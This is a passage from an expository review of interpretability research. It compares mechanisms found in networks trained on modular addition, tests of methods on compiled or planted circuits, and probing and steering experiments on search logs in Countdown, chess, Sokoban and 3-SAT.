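cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

In the example, 1 gets the highest possible score of 1. Its neighbour 2 gets 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the circle, gets −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are much closer together. At frequency 1, the number next to the right answer would score 0.998, so a little noise could make it outscore the right answer. The trained network instead used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number next to it about −2. Some other wrong answers score higher than that, but none reaches 5.

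Nanda and colleagues tested this account by intervening on the network as well as by fitting formulas to its neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. Replacing the activations of all 433 with their formulas raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss substantially, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

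The same network also shows that a mechanism can change while the answers stay the same. It began by memorising its training pairs. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the training data, its loss stayed flat on both the training pairs and new pairs. Over the same period, deleting the five frequencies from its output increasingly damaged its answers on the training pairs, so it was gradually shifting from memory to trigonometry. Its performance on new pairs suddenly improved only after that.

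### Clock and Pizza

Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can solve modular addition in a different way. They called the method above the Clock algorithm. It must multiply quantities that depend on the two inputs, which a transformer can do in its attention layer by computing weights from the inputs and multiplying the inputs by them. Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and another with constant attention weights, so that its attention layer could only add. Both learned to add modulo 59.

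They concluded that the network with constant attention used an algorithm they called Pizza. It also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint of the two inputs. For 10 and 3 on the clock face, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°. For 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, it is (−0.93, −0.25), at 195°. Both points lie on one line through the centre, and doubling either angle gives 30° (195° doubled is 390°, a full turn plus 30°). Every answer has a line like this, and the regions nearest to it look like two opposite slices of a pizza. The network has to identify which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

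Doubling the angle does not require multiplying the inputs. For any angle *t*,

|cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*

and a network can build absolute values from ReLU neurons, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The approximation is rough. At 15° the left side is 0.71 and the right side 0.87. The trained network used a more complicated combination of terms on the same principle.

The two algorithms produce different output scores. In the Pizza algorithm, the score has an extra factor, |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table gives the score of the correct answer on the clock face for three pairs of inputs.

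| Inputs | Correct answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 7 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The last pair lies on opposite sides of the circle, so its midpoint is the centre, which belongs to no slice. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their sum is different. A Pizza network therefore needs several circles with different frequencies, because inputs opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

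Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the trained networks. When they kept only one of the constant-attention network's circles, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its output scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. They also trained many networks with attention partway between constant and ordinary, and found a fairly sharp switch from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks switched at a larger share. Every network in that comparison got all of its validation examples right, so accuracy did not show which algorithm a network used.

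Many of the networks fitted neither description. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and for networks with two to four layers the figure was between 6% and 12%. In some of the rest, the numbers lay along a line or a looping curve. Zhong and colleagues did not explain those algorithms.

### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the Clock and Pizza result in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded one network of each kind from those that Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the values that reach them just after the attention layer. If the Clock network had already added the angles by then, every pair of inputs would lie on the rim of a circle. Instead, the pairs filled a disc, as they do when a network averages two points. The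 disc looked almost identical to the one from the Pizza network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that both networks implement the same algorithm and that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues describe it, does not arise naturally.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) had earlier taken the milder position that the circuits differ in detail but follow one general plan. The plan resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In the networks, each neuron is active when the answer falls in a group of numbers that are close together on the circle for that neuron's frequency. Combining a few frequencies leaves only one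 candidate. McCracken and colleagues compare the variation between networks to different implementations of breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a graph, which remains the same algorithm whether the programmer stores the data in a linked list or a queue.

The evidence about the disc is strong, but it concerns only one step, and two networks can share that step and differ later. Zhong and colleagues measured a difference at the output, where the correct answer's score depended strongly on the distance between the inputs in one network and much less in the other. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail the word "algorithm" should cover. Researchers know the task, addition modulo 59, completely and have full access to both very small networks, but they still disagree about whether the networks compute the answer in the same way.

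Researchers have also disagreed about how networks learn a related task, combining permutations (reorderings of a list). One group proposed that a generalised version of the Clock explains this too. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues then analysed networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

Earlier studies found that networks trained on multiplication modulo a prime used nearly all frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that these studies measured the wrong frequencies. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. For instance, 3⁴ = 4, 3⁵ = 5 and 3³ = 6. One can therefore multiply 4 by 5 by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁹. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁹ = 3³ = 6, which is the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. If one orders the numbers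 by exponent instead of by size, a few frequencies are enough to describe the network, much as the Othello board became readable once the labels changed from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours".

### Putting the mechanism in first

All of these disputes concern mechanisms that training produced. Researchers can avoid them by planting a mechanism of their own choosing.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) builds transformers with known mechanisms without any training. It is a compiler that translates programs into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what transformer layers can do. For example, a program might compute, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". It first marks each letter as 1 if it is an "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages the marks up to the current position.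 For the text "x a x b", the results are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. Tracr turns the marking step into a layer of neurons and the averaging step into an attention layer. It also gives each variable its own directions in the activations. A researcher can then check whether an interpretability method finds the marks and the average where Tracr put them.

Compiled networks may be too easy a test for interpretability methods because they differ from trained networks in several ways. Their weights are not learned from data, and most are zero. Each variable has its own space, whereas trained networks often seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap. Lindner and colleagues recognised this difference and experimented with compressing compiled networks into fewer dimensions. A compiled network also contains only the program, so a method never has to separate the mechanism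 from memorised examples or partly learned alternatives.

InterpBench, by Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), is a collection of small transformers that are trained rather than compiled. It uses interchange intervention training, introduced by Geiger and colleagues (2022). Researchers normally use interchange interventions, which swap activations between two runs, to test a finished network. Gupta and colleagues also use these swaps during training. The network is penalised when it gets an ordinary answer wrong and when a swap produces a different output from the one expected under the target algorithm. Most of the target algorithms are the kind of program that Tracr can compile.

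With these two penalties alone, components outside the planned circuit could still influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap the activations of those components during training and add a third penalty for any resulting change in the output. Because the intended circuit is known, they can count the components that a circuit-finding method wrongly includes or leaves out.

The weights in InterpBench come from gradual adjustment on data, as in ordinary training, and look more natural than compiled ones. But ordinary training rewards only correct answers, while InterpBench adds penalties that push the network to keep each variable in one place and leave the other components idle. These penalties may make the network unusually tidy. The training also enforces the intended circuit only approximately, on the pairs of inputs that researchers sampled, and it determines which component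 carries a variable but not how the component computes it. The mechanism is even less certain when researchers plant a behaviour in a large language model by training on examples, because the examples specify what the model should do but little about how it should do it.

### A replacement that gives the right outputs

Knowing the mechanism can reveal errors that comparing outputs would miss. Olah (2025) gives an example involving transcoders in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic. A transcoder is a second network that researchers train to predict the output of one layer of a model from that layer's input. They penalise it during training for having many units active at once, hoping that each unit, or feature, will be easy to understand. They then study the transcoder in place of the original layer. Olah asks whether the transcoder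 computes its outputs in the same way as the layer.

The original layer in the toy model takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each. Its mechanism is known exactly because it was written by hand. Each number has two ReLU neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on random inputs recovered these neurons almost perfectly.

He then made one input unusually common, at 5% of the training data. It had a 1 in each of the first three positions and zeros everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an additional feature that was active on this input and produced the whole output at once. The original layer has no such feature and treats each position separately. But the transcoder's training rewards using few active features, and it can handle the common input with one instead of three.

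Suppose, as an illustration, that the memorised feature adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2, and writes the result into all three outputs. On the common input (1, 1, 1), it gives 3 − 2 = 1 in each position, which is correct. If the third input is lowered to 0.5, the original layer returns (1, 1, 0.5), but the memorised feature on its own returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The feature makes the first output depend on the third input, which never happens in the original layer.

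This kind of false dependence shows up in the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Olah therefore added a penalty for differences between the two Jacobians. The memorised feature disappeared, though some remaining features were slightly off. He doesn't recommend matching the Jacobian perfectly in real models, because he expects overlapping features to blur it. He asks readers to treat the note as preliminary, with low confidence in its claims.

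A transcoder can drift only so far from the original, because it replaces one layer at a time and has to produce the right output after each. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same contents in memory after every step, which would probably make them the same algorithm. Even so, the transcoder in the example drifted within a single layer, and Olah could tell only because he had written the original himself. Researchers would have much more trouble with a language model, because language models probably do memorise some of their training data. A feature that responds to one particular passage could reflect something in the model or be an artefact of the transcoder.

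### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Even perfect agreement under intervention may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tried two common strategies. The first finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interprets it. The second starts with a candidate algorithm and searches the activations for the algorithm's variables, using interventions as the test.

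Neither strategy gave a unique answer. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and each could be open to more than one interpretation. Several algorithms could also match the network, and the same algorithm could match it in more than one place.

A network with two neurons is enough to see how this can happen. Let the inputs *a* and *b* be 0 or 1, and let

- *h*₁ = ReLU(*a* + *b*)
- *h*₂ = ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1)

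with output *h*₁ − 2*h*₂. If both inputs are 0, the output is 0. If one of them is 1, the output is 1, and if both are, it is 2 − 2 = 0. The network therefore computes XOR.

On one reading, *h*₁ counts how many inputs are 1 and *h*₂ records whether both are. The network takes the count and subtracts 2 if both are 1. On another reading, the network represents "at least one input is 1" as *h*₁ − *h*₂, which equals 0, 1 and 1 in the three cases. The output is then "at least one" minus "both". Every interchange intervention on these variables gives the result the corresponding algorithm predicts, so both readings get a perfect score.

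The tests do rule out some explanations. XOR can also be written as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*", but this network can't be computing those two conditions separately, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce exactly the same activations.

For this network, the two successful readings seem to be one mechanism in different notation, since simple arithmetic converts one into the other. That is harder to argue for the cases in which Méloux and colleagues found distinct circuits with the same behaviour. They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique, since one that predicts the network's behaviour and lets people control it may be good enough. But the choice of explanation can matter to someone who wants to know whether a model will behave the same way in a new situation, because two explanations that agree on every tested input may make different predictions on other inputs.

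Even when a mechanism is planted, as in a network compiled from a Tracr program, the program gives us only one correct description of the network. A method that returns a different description might be wrong, or it might have found another that fits the weights equally well. A simple comparison with the program would count both as errors.

### The microprocessor

The best-known test of analysis methods on a system that people already understood comes from neuroscience. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) analysed a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They knew how its roughly 3,500 transistors were connected and could record every one, which is far more than anyone can do with a brain. They treated three games (*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*) as the chip's behaviours and applied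 standard methods of analysing brains to it.

One of these methods was to disable transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage. Disabling some transistors stopped only one of the games from starting. Each of these transistors does a small piece of general-purpose work that only one game happened to need at that point, but someone who knew nothing about the chip might conclude that it contains *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, although the chip has no transistors dedicated to brightness. Another method, which summarises the activity as a few recurring patterns, picked up some real signals, such as the chip's clock. The methods found structure in the data but did not reveal how the chip is organised to fetch instructions, decode them and carry them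 out.

Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from microprocessors. Brains evolved, whereas a small team of engineers designed the 6502, and neurons have far more connections than transistors and work in parallel to a much greater degree. Jonas and Kording therefore advise caution in generalising, but they don't think these differences excuse the failure. Krakauer and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, drew a different lesson from the study. They argued that researchers should first analyse carefully what a system does, because recordings are hard to interpret without an account of the behaviour they are supposed to explain. "Runs *Donkey Kong*" is a poor description of what a processor does, and more data about transistors would not have improved it.

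Modular addition complicates that advice, since the task can be described in one line and researchers still found several mechanisms for it. The objection about design also applies to artificial networks. A Tracr network is closer to the 6502 than to a language model, because people chose its parts and gave each one a function. If a method fails on such a network, there is little reason to trust it on a messier one, but a method that succeeds may do so because the design is tidy.

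## What does a recorded search add?

A record of board-game moves leaves out the options that the players considered and rejected. If someone solves a puzzle by trial and error and writes down each attempt, the record also includes the options that failed and the points where the solver backtracked.

A search log gives researchers a better test for probes. During one search, the answer to "can this still succeed?" may switch between yes and no several times while the puzzle stays the same. If a probe's output tracks those changes, the puzzle's difficulty can't explain the probe's success.

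### Putting a search into words

Gandhi and colleagues, whose Stream of Search model learned Countdown from written searches, began by listing the parts a search can have, including the current state, the goal, the choice of what to explore next, the check for whether the goal has been reached, and backtracking. A search may also use a heuristic (a rough estimate of how far a state is from the goal) and pruning (discarding options that look unpromising).

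A search log can include or omit any of these parts. Gandhi and colleagues wrote out the states, the goal, the choices, the goal checks and the backtracking. They left out the heuristics, the pruning and the value of each state because they expected a model to develop its own versions of these. The log therefore doesn't record whether a state is worth pursuing. If a network's activations contain that information, the network didn't simply copy it from the log.

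The training data came from 12 simple search programs working on 500,000 puzzles with four numbers each. Some programs were breadth-first, comparing several options at each level before going deeper. Others were depth-first, following one line to its end before trying another. About 57% of the searches found a solution. A model with 250 million parameters, trained on all the searches, including those that failed, solved 51% of puzzles with new sets of numbers. A second model, trained on clean solutions to all 500,000 puzzles, solved 26%.

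The first model also made about two arithmetic mistakes per search, so a log written by a model can contain states that no legal move produces. A label for such a state describes the numbers the model wrote rather than the correct ones.

### Finding the dead ends

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a puzzle small enough to label by hand. The player must make 10 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once. If results must be positive whole numbers, there are nine legal first moves.

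| First move | Numbers left | What they can make | Is 10 still reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 5, 5 | 10, 25, 1 | Yes |
| 3 − 2 = 1 | 1, 5 | 6, 4, 5 | No |
| 2 × 3 = 6 | 5, 6 | 11, 1, 30 | No |
| 2 + 5 = 7 | 3, 7 | 10, 4, 21 | Yes |
| 5 − 2 = 3 | 3, 3 | 6, 9, 1 | No |
| 2 × 5 = 10 | 3, 10 | 13, 7, 30 | No |
| 3 + 5 = 8 | 2, 8 | 10, 6, 16, 4 | Yes |
| 5 − 3 = 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | No |
| 3 × 5 = 15 | 2, 15 | 17, 13, 30 | No |

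Only three first moves keep the target reachable, and all of them lead to the same sum, 2 + 3 + 5.

The labels come from working backwards. Let *S* be the numbers left and *T* the target. If one number is left, the reachability *R*(*S*) is 1 when that number is *T* and 0 otherwise. If more are left,

*R*(*S*) = max *R*(*S′*)

where the maximum runs over every state *S′* that is one legal move away. A state is thus reachable if at least one of its successors is. A program applies this rule to the last moves first and then passes the answers up to the earlier states.

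The result depends on the puzzle's rules. The move 2 × 5 = 10 reaches the target at once but leaves the 3 unused, so it counts as a dead end here. It would win if leftover numbers were allowed.

Full enumeration stays practical for somewhat larger puzzles. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) notes that a puzzle with four numbers has 1,152 possible paths. The first move has 24 options, from six pairs and four operations, the second has 12 and the third has 4. The same calculation gives about 2.8 million paths for six numbers, which is still a small job for a computer.

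Zhang and colleagues print the log that a depth-first program writes for the puzzle with 2, 3 and 5. The table below shows the log's main lines, and the last column adds the labels found by enumeration.

| Line in the log | What happens | Is 10 reachable from here? |
|---|---|---|
| `Current State: 10:[2, 3, 5]` | The search starts | Yes |
| `Exploring Operation: 2*5=10` | It tries a first option, leaving 3 and 10 | No |
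| `13,10 unequal: No Solution` | 3 + 10 misses | No |
| `7,10 unequal: No Solution` | 10 − 3 misses | No |
| `Moving to Node #0` | It returns to the start | Yes |
| `Exploring Operation: 2*3=6` | It tries a second option, leaving 5 and 6, and fails twice more | No |
| `Moving to Node #0` | It returns to the start again | Yes |
| `Exploring Operation: 2+3=5` | It tries a third option, leaving 5 and 5 | Yes |
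| `10,10 equal: Goal Reached` | 5 + 5 succeeds | Yes |

The log alone would not justify these labels. After 2 × 5 = 10, the program tries 3 + 10 and 10 − 3 but never 3 × 10, presumably because its heuristic rules out results as far from the target as 30. The log therefore records only two failed continuations, so we need the enumeration to know that all of them fail.

A network trained on such logs may also learn to imitate the program that wrote them. Qin and colleagues trained one model on depth-first logs and another on only the solutions found in those logs. The number of wrong endings the first model visited before solving a puzzle correlated with the number the depth-first program visited. The second model solved most puzzles within ten attempts, but the set it solved overlapped much less with the program's than the first model's did. A signal inside a log-trained network might therefore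 track when this program tends to turn back, rather than whether the target is still reachable. Separating the two requires labels that don't come from the program's behaviour.

### ChainSearch

Nwadike and colleagues built their experiment around that kind of label. Their version of Countdown, called ChainSearch, gives the player six numbers and a target between 100 and 999. Results must be positive whole numbers, and the player may leave some numbers unused. Each step of the written trace shows the numbers before and after an operation. BACK marks a return to an earlier state, SUCCESS marks that the target has been reached, and the trace ends with the full expression.

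The 3-million-parameter model, a four-layer transformer, trained first on about 6.9 million random searches made of valid steps, and then on about 808,000 solutions from a search program. It solved 71% of new puzzles. Its failures on the other 29% provided the negative examples that a probe needs.

They also kept all puzzles with the same target in the same data split. For example, 8 × 25 + 2 makes 202 from the numbers 1, 2, 6, 8, 25 and 50, and it still works if a 3 replaces the 1. The traces for these two puzzles are almost identical, so a probe trained on one could classify the other correctly through memorisation.

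Every position in a trace received two labels, reachability and final-answer correctness. Reachability can change with each step, but final-answer correctness is the same at every position because it indicates whether the whole trace ends in a correct expression.

### Labels that need checking

A search program can abandon a state that leads to a solution, so a BACK in the log doesn't always mark a dead end. In one of Nwadike and colleagues' training examples, the program has to make 202 from 1, 2, 6, 8, 25 and 50. It first computes 8 × 25 = 200 and goes back, then does the same with 6 × 25 = 150 and 6 × 50 = 300. Finally it computes 8 × 25 again and adds 2.

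None of the three abandoned states was a dead end:

- After 8 × 25 = 200, the solution is 200 + 2.
- After 6 × 25 = 150, the solution is 150 + 50 + 2.
- After 6 × 50 = 300, the player can ignore the 300 and make 8 × 25 + 2.

The mistaken example described earlier, with a target of 425, fits this pattern. The search program backtracks from a state that could still lead to the target, and the paper presents that state as a dead end.

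Nwadike and colleagues call their reachability labels exact, but their appendix doesn't describe the solver that produced them. It describes two other programs, one that lists the solvable puzzles with their answers and one that writes the training traces. The second program uses a modified form of A*, a standard search method that always continues from the state with the best score. Its scores come from human players' rules of thumb, which can lead it away from a good state.

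If the labels came from full enumeration, the error is only in the text. If they came from a search that stops early, some live states are mislabeled and the reachability results are less reliable than they look. Five numbers allow at most 46,080 sequences of moves, so checking the labels would take little effort. The results for final-answer correctness don't have this problem, since anyone can evaluate an expression and compare it with the target.

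A probe for reachability could score well just by detecting how many numbers are left, even if the reachability labels are correct. A board with five numbers usually offers many more ways to reach a target than a board with two, so dead ends probably become more common as the numbers run out. Comparing only states with the same count of remaining numbers would remove that cue.

### What a score of 0.94 means

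Nwadike and colleagues report their probe results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a probe gives two successful traces the scores 0.9 and 0.6, and two failed ones 0.7 and 0.2. The successful trace scores higher in three of the four pairs of one successful and one failed trace, so the AUROC is 0.75. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't rise when a probe simply predicts the more common answer.

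The AUROC for final-answer correctness was above chance early in the trace, dipped slightly, and then rose to about 0.94 by the end. The curve looked much the same when the researchers excluded traces with more than eight BACKs, so a few long searches don't explain its shape.

A high score at the end of the trace is not very surprising, because the model has usually written its answer by then and the probe may only be detecting whether the search appeared to finish properly. Early in the trace, some of the signal may come from the puzzle's difficulty, since a model fails more often on hard puzzles whether or not it tracks its progress.

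Zhang and colleagues tested how well the puzzle alone predicts whether a model will succeed, using two of their own Countdown models. A classifier given only the target and the starting numbers reached AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.91. Much of this came from mixing puzzles with more and fewer starting numbers, because the count alone gave 0.80 and 0.85. Every ChainSearch puzzle has six numbers, so the puzzle alone is probably less predictive there. Still, without a floor like the one Garg calculated for Othello, we can't tell how much of the 0.94 reflects the search.

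Reachability avoids this difficulty because it changes within a trace. The two labels also seem to correspond to different directions in the activations. Nwadike and colleagues computed a direction for each label from the difference between class averages. In the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in the text to another, the cosine similarity between the two directions was around 0.5, or an angle of about 60°.

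### Steering the search

Nwadike and colleagues tested whether these directions could improve the model's reasoning by adding them to its activations and having it solve each puzzle again. They obtained the directions from the weights of a probe, from the difference between class averages, and by direct optimisation, which adjusts a vector until it makes correct final expressions more likely. They then counted the puzzles that the model solved only with steering and those it solved only without it.

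In one condition, steering along the difference between averages fixed 5 of 256 puzzles and broke 4. To see how much this tells us, score each fixed puzzle as 1, each broken one as −1 and the rest as 0. The average score is (5 − 4)/256 = 0.0039, a net gain of 0.4 percentage points. The variance of the scores is

(5 + 4)/256 − 0.0039² ≈ 0.035

and the standard error of the average is √(0.035/256) ≈ 0.0117, or 1.2 points. A 95% margin is about twice that, so the gain is 0.4 points, give or take about 2.3. (With so few changed puzzles, the margin is itself approximate.)

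The table applies the same calculation to two other conditions.

| Direction | Puzzles fixed | Puzzles broken | Net change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 5 | 4 | +0.4 ± 2.3 |
| Direct optimisation | 5 | 3 | +0.8 ± 2.2 |
| Probe weights, in all 22 attention heads | 3 | 7 | −1.6 ± 2.4 |

All three results are compatible with no effect, but the first two are also compatible with a gain of nearly 3 points. Running all 16,114 puzzles in the held-out test set would cut the margin to about 0.3 points, if steering changed answers at the same rate there. Nwadike and colleagues used the smaller samples as a first screen.

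The researchers tried 236 conditions, which partly makes up for this, and found no consistent benefit. Steering at several kinds of position mostly broke more puzzles. However, in the comparison of steering strengths they show, they tried each setting on only 16 validation puzzles. If steering changes about 9 answers in 256, it will change about half an answer on average in a sample of 16, so they could have missed a better strength.

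It's also unclear whether steering toward "reachable" should produce more correct answers. Suppose the network does represent that 3 and 10 can't make 10, and this representation determines when it goes back. Steering toward "reachable" would then keep the model on branches that can't succeed, and steering the other way would make it leave branches that can. Neither change would help it find a better move, so we would expect steering to change how often the model writes BACK. Nwadike and colleagues counted this, and the changes varied with the method, component and position without a clear pattern.

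Direct optimisation has a similar problem. The researchers trained the vector to favour a correct expression at the end of a trace the model had already written. If the trace had failed, they used the search program's solution as the ending, so the vector learned to favour an answer the written search had not found, which isn't the same as learning to search well.

The experiment is good evidence that adjusting any one of these directions is not a simple way to improve this model's reasoning, but it is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

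### An intervention that changes the verdict

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, got a clear causal result from Countdown by studying a narrower behaviour. They trained a general language model of 3 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and a fixed layout. The training made the model's output very regular. It writes one attempt after another and marks each with "this works" or with "not" and the target number.

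When the model gives a verdict, it has to compare its result with a target that appears far back in the prompt. Lee and colleagues therefore looked for attention heads that put at least 10% of their attention on the target when an attempt was correct, and found 33 among 576. They switched these heads off whenever a verdict was due, on 300 puzzles that the model had originally solved and confirmed. The model almost always failed to confirm its correct solutions and went on searching indefinitely. Switching off three of the heads had nearly the same effect.

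The three heads are only part of the mechanism, and Lee and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Other ways of ranking the heads produced different sets that also stopped the confirmation, although every set they list includes the same head in layer 17. A fairly plain interpretation of the intervention is that a model that can't look up the target has nothing to compare its result with, so it defaults to "not" because most attempts fail. The result shows where the target enters the comparison, but less about how the model carries out the comparison.

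They also trained linear probes, which distinguished the two verdicts with more than 90% accuracy in most layers. The labels came from the model's own words, so they are ground truth about what the model wrote. Ground truth about the task would come from the arithmetic. The two kinds of label agree whenever the model's verdicts are right, so in those cases a probe's accuracy can't show which kind it is tracking.

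Steering can separate them. In one example, the model had to reach 46 using 3, 87 and 38. It computed 87 − 38 + 3 = 52 and rejected the result. When Lee and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations, the model wrote the same sum but announced that it had succeeded, so the direction changed the verdict and not the arithmetic. They present only a few such examples, and in one of them the steered model first accepted a wrong answer and then went back to searching.

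This doesn't contradict the ChainSearch result. Lee and colleagues tested whether an intervention changes the model's output about an attempt, while Nwadike and colleagues tested whether it makes the model find more solutions. The steered model with the target of 46 would pass the first test but fail the second.

### Look-ahead and plans without a log

Researchers have also found causal evidence of search-like computation in networks that output no record of a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine. The engine normally combines this network with a separate search program, but they examined the network alone, which chooses a move from the current position in a single pass.

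The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares like a word in a sentence, so every square has its own activations. In one of the paper's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

They tested this with an interchange intervention. For each puzzle, they made a second board with one small change, picked so that it strongly affected Leela's choice but barely affected a weaker network's. They ran Leela on both boards and copied the activations for one square at one layer from the second run into the first. At layer 10, copying the square where the third move lands lowered the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. When they excluded the altered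 square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect from any remaining square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

They then found a single attention head that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting that one connection to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

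The known answers here come from a public collection of puzzles annotated with the best line of play. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and the weaker network didn't, which reduced 900,000 to about 22,500. In 83% of those, compared with 47% before the selection, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects were weaker in puzzles without this feature. The finding is therefore that Leela looks ahead in some positions, particularly those with this feature.

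The Leela study left out the puzzles the network failed because the annotation gives only the best line. If the network had followed some other line, this would have been hard to show without knowing which line to look for. A search log could help because it also records the wrong lines.

A later study, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on some of the harder puzzles, which it describes as forgotten, to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works normally but is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. A representation can thus influence the output in some positions and be overridden in others.

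In Sokoban, the known answers come from the agent's later moves. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* labels each square by whether the agent next pushes a box off it, and in which direction. A second set of labels does the same for the agent's own steps onto the square. Researchers can assign these labels only after the level is over. The labels describe what the agent did, which may not be the best plan or even a successful one.

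Each probe had only 160 weights and read only the activations at a single square. Together, the probes' outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Changing these representations could make the agent form and carry out a different plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* takes the analysis down to the channels that hold planned moves and the weights that extend them.

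In one level, the probes showed the agent starting on an obvious route, then replacing it with a longer one that worked. This looks like backtracking inside the network. But the labels used to train the probes cover only pushes the agent made, so there is no independent record of the route it dropped. A written search would contain that record, but it would help only if it reflected what the network was computing.

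## Does the search record show what the network computes?

A search log can be accurate in every line and still mislead a researcher about what the network computes. The log contains the current state, so a probe may succeed by picking up information already in the text. The steps before a state may also predict its label, so a network can predict the label correctly without evaluating the state. And the network may reach its answer by a computation that the log doesn't describe.

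### Labels that the text gives away

The Othello probes were informative partly because the board never appeared in the network's input. A Countdown log, however, lists the numbers left after every move, so a probe that recovers them from the activations shows only that the network retains what it has just written.

Reachability is a better label because the log doesn't state it, but a probe may still be able to infer it from other features of the text. In the puzzle with 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 10, the first moves that keep the target reachable happen to be the three additions. A probe that detected only plus signs would label all nine first moves correctly. No single cue is likely to work this well across thousands of puzzles, but a probe can combine many weak ones, such as how large the remaining numbers are and how often the model has backtracked.

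### One state, two histories

Whether a state can still lead to a solution doesn't depend on how the search reached it, but a network trained on search logs may learn to rely on the route anyway.

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested for this on four tasks: the logic puzzle 3-SAT, colouring a graph so that neighbours differ, stacking blocks into a goal arrangement, and parsing ambiguous expressions. Most of the results concern 3-SAT, where the player sets each variable to true or false so that every clause on a list holds. One clause might be "not *a*, or *b*, or not *c*". If *a* is true and *b* is false, making *c* true violates the clause, so the search has to go back and make *c* false.

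After each choice, an ordinary program worked out which values were now forced, and it exposed any contradiction. The network chose the next variable and its value, or went back. The correct rule was to go back if the current state contained an exposed contradiction. Checking for one is a narrower task than determining whether a solution is still reachable, since a state can have no solution long before any contradiction appears.

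The researchers use "verifier" to mean the part of the network's behaviour that determines whether it goes back. A state-based verifier depends only on the problem and the current state, while a history-based one also depends on earlier steps. They trained transformers with about 6 million parameters on 5,000 solver logs. One version had ordinary attention and could use the whole log. The other had a mask that stopped each step from attending to earlier steps, which forced its verifier to be state-based.

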